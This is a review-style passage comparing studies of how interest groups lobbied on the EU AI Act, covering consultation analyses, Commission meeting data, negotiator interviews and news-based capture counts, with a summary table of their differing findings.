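Loehr (2022) analysed the submissions by computer before Lake did. His master's thesis at Lund University, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used computer-assisted content analysis to study how interest groups had shaped the Act through the public consultation. He found that civil society, the smaller coalition, had more success than anticipated. He avoided interviews because he thought that questioning the people under study could influence the result. An algorithm treats every paper alike, but the researcher still chooses the texts and the counting method, and those choices can introduce bias.

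Loehr finished in the summer of 2022, before the Council or Parliament had adopted a position, so his result covers only an early stage of the law. Some of civil society's best-documented gains came later. Civil society could also have had more success than anticipated and still have had less than industry.

Word statistics are better at showing what lobbyists talked about than whether they succeeded. *Shifting battlegrounds* used them to study the topics of lobbying on the GDPR. Its researchers obtained all the lobby papers from two consultations through a freedom of information request and applied a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together. In the first phase, companies tried to influence what the law would include and leave out. Later they dealt with the more specific interests of other groups.

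### Meetings and changed wording

In the draft paper *Does Access Mean Success* (2024), Logeart, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, studied 482 regulations for which the Commission published a complete draft, took comments for four weeks and then adopted the final text. Because the draft and final text were the same kind of document, she could see exactly what had changed after the comments came in.

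Logeart's data include 129,153 comments from 2015 to 2023, about 93% of them from citizens. She counted a comment as successful if a change in the binding text matched what the comment asked for. She identified matches in two ways, by looking for reused wording and by using the language model GPT-4. The first method is transparent but can miss requests that officials granted in their own words. The second is more flexible, but she describes it as a black box.

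She then matched the comments with the Commission's records of meetings between interest groups and commissioners or directors-general, who head its departments. Among similar comments, those from organisations with access were 25% more likely to succeed. If 8 in 100 comparable comments succeeded without access, 10 in 100 would succeed with it. The effect came mainly from meetings with the Commission's presidency and with directors-general, and it was strongest for organisations that had many meetings.

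Organisations that meet officials might have more success because they give them information, know how the Commission works, write better comments or have personal connections. Only the personal connections should be lost when officials change. Logeart used the arrival of a new Commission in December 2019 to separate these explanations and found that connections mattered most. In 2024 she called this evidence suggestive. By October 2025, when the paper was still unpublished, she was more confident and called connections "the key driver of success through access" (Logeart, 2025).

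Logeart's sample covers only rules that the Commission adopts without a vote in Parliament or the Council, so it excludes the AI Act. Her result therefore can't be applied to the Act's trilogue, where the Commission was one of three parties. It is more relevant to later rules made under the Act, since the Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk or add listed uses through the kind of rule she studied.

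Commenting also did little to make up for a lack of access. Organisations that both commented and met the Commission averaged about 20 meetings each, compared with between six and seven for all organisations that had meetings. Organisations with access wrote 32% of the comments from organisations, and business associations with access wrote 46% of the comments from business associations.

Logeart treats the published draft as the text that the Commission would have adopted without comments. Her method therefore misses the success of groups that had already shaped the draft, because they had no reason to ask for changes. Officials may also have made some changes for their own reasons. Matching similar comments reduces this second problem, because comments from groups with and without access should then be equally likely to coincide with such changes.

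### What negotiators and journalists reported

Almost nobody outside the Council saw how it arrived at its text, so Padeiro (2024) interviewed seven anonymous negotiators from different member states for *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, his master's thesis at the Lisbon university ISCTE. The interviews took place between May and July 2024 and covered lobbying by Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Padeiro had been an intern at Portugal's representation in Brussels, which may have helped him find the negotiators.

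The negotiators agreed that lobbying was a normal part of the work and that position papers were the companies' main tool. Several found the papers useful for understanding the technology, especially where governments lacked expertise. Others thought the papers were lobbying "disguised as information". According to some negotiators, companies first approached many governments and then concentrated on those whose interests matched their own. One said Google's lobbyists were aggressive and had called private phone numbers, while Apple's and Amazon's were more restrained.

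The most valuable testimony concerns general-purpose AI. One negotiator said that the companies lobbied intensely to delay or soften the rules, and that as a result the Council left them to a later act of the Commission. Two others agreed that the companies influenced the discussion but said they did not get everything they wanted. This strengthens the case that lobbying contributed to the Czech compromise of 2022. However, the practical objections that critics such as Alex Engler were raising in public at the same time may also have contributed, and the interviews took place about two years after the compromise.

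The negotiators disagreed about whether lobbying had slowed the Act down. Two blamed the complexity of the subject, and two others said the mass of papers from companies had caused confusion and delay. Padeiro places a fifth negotiator on both sides in different parts of the thesis.

His conclusion that the final Act "reflected precisely their preferences" goes further than his interviews support. He writes at the start that he assumes lobbying had influence and seeks to demonstrate its impact. He counts the risk-based approach as a success for the companies' lobbying of the Council, but the Commission had proposed that approach in the 2020 White Paper and included it in the 2021 draft. The final Act also puts direct duties on developers of general-purpose models, which the companies had tried to avoid.

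Written records could settle some of these disagreements, but governments rarely release them. Vidal (2025) wrote in *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation* that she and a colleague spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of their meetings and correspondence with large technology companies about AI, and received "minimal disclosures, vague justifications". Researchers therefore often know more about how companies lobbied than about what they achieved. *Platform lobbying*, a case study by Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024) of the negotiations on the Digital Services Act, identifies five strategies of corporate influence, including coalition building and public relations.

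In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and found 249 instances. Two people read each article separately. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and none in common in 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

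The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, which they had built from stories about regulation and capture, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Only 26 of the Reuters articles date from the months of the trilogue, a period that also included an AI summit in Britain.

Some of the mechanisms also count it as capture when a minister repeats industry's arguments and plays down others, whether or not a company persuaded the minister. The researchers state that their results don't show whether any mechanism affected a law, so the total of 249 doesn't measure how much companies changed the AI Act. The study is more useful as a record of the arguments in circulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15.

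### Why the results differ

The studies of success give four different answers about who did well.

| Study | Evidence | Compared with | Who did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loehr | Consultation texts | A stage before July 2022 | Civil society, more than expected |
| Lake | Topics of 326 papers from 2020 | White Paper and final Act | Papers about regulatory design |
| Logeart | Comments on 482 other regulations | Changes between draft and final text | Organisations with access to the Commission |
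| Padeiro | Memories of seven negotiators | The Council's work and the final Act | The five largest technology companies |

The researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by industry. Lake's industry group lost the most similarity, but companies were also prominent in the technical governance group, which lost the least. His results therefore show that papers about cost and legal certainty came to resemble the law less than papers about standards and oversight, not that companies did badly. Padeiro looked at five very large companies, whose interests often differ from those of a manufacturer or a small software firm.

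The result also depends on which earlier text a study compares with the final Act. On general-purpose AI, for example, Google did well compared with Parliament's position of June 2023, because the Act dropped the requirement for independent experts, but badly compared with the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no rules for such models. Padeiro's negotiators had the Council's 2022 text in mind instead.

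Different laws may also favour different groups. Logeart notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether business does better. Bunea (2013) found that it did in five environmental consultations. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall found the opposite overall, though business could still defend its interests when few groups were in conflict or Parliament had a restricted role. The regulations Logeart studied never went to a vote in Parliament, and she found that the higher success rate of business came from business groups with access. Many groups opposed each other over the AI Act and Parliament had an equal say, so business should have had a harder time if the findings of Dür and his co-authors apply.

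Studies that start from submissions also leave out everyone who sent none. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), from the University of Amsterdam, examines how perceived success varies with lobbying activity, because little is known about groups that reach their goals without lobbying. For example, a recruitment agency that ranks applicants with AI got the same 16-month delay from the 2026 amendment as the companies that had asked for one, even if it had never written to the EU institutions.
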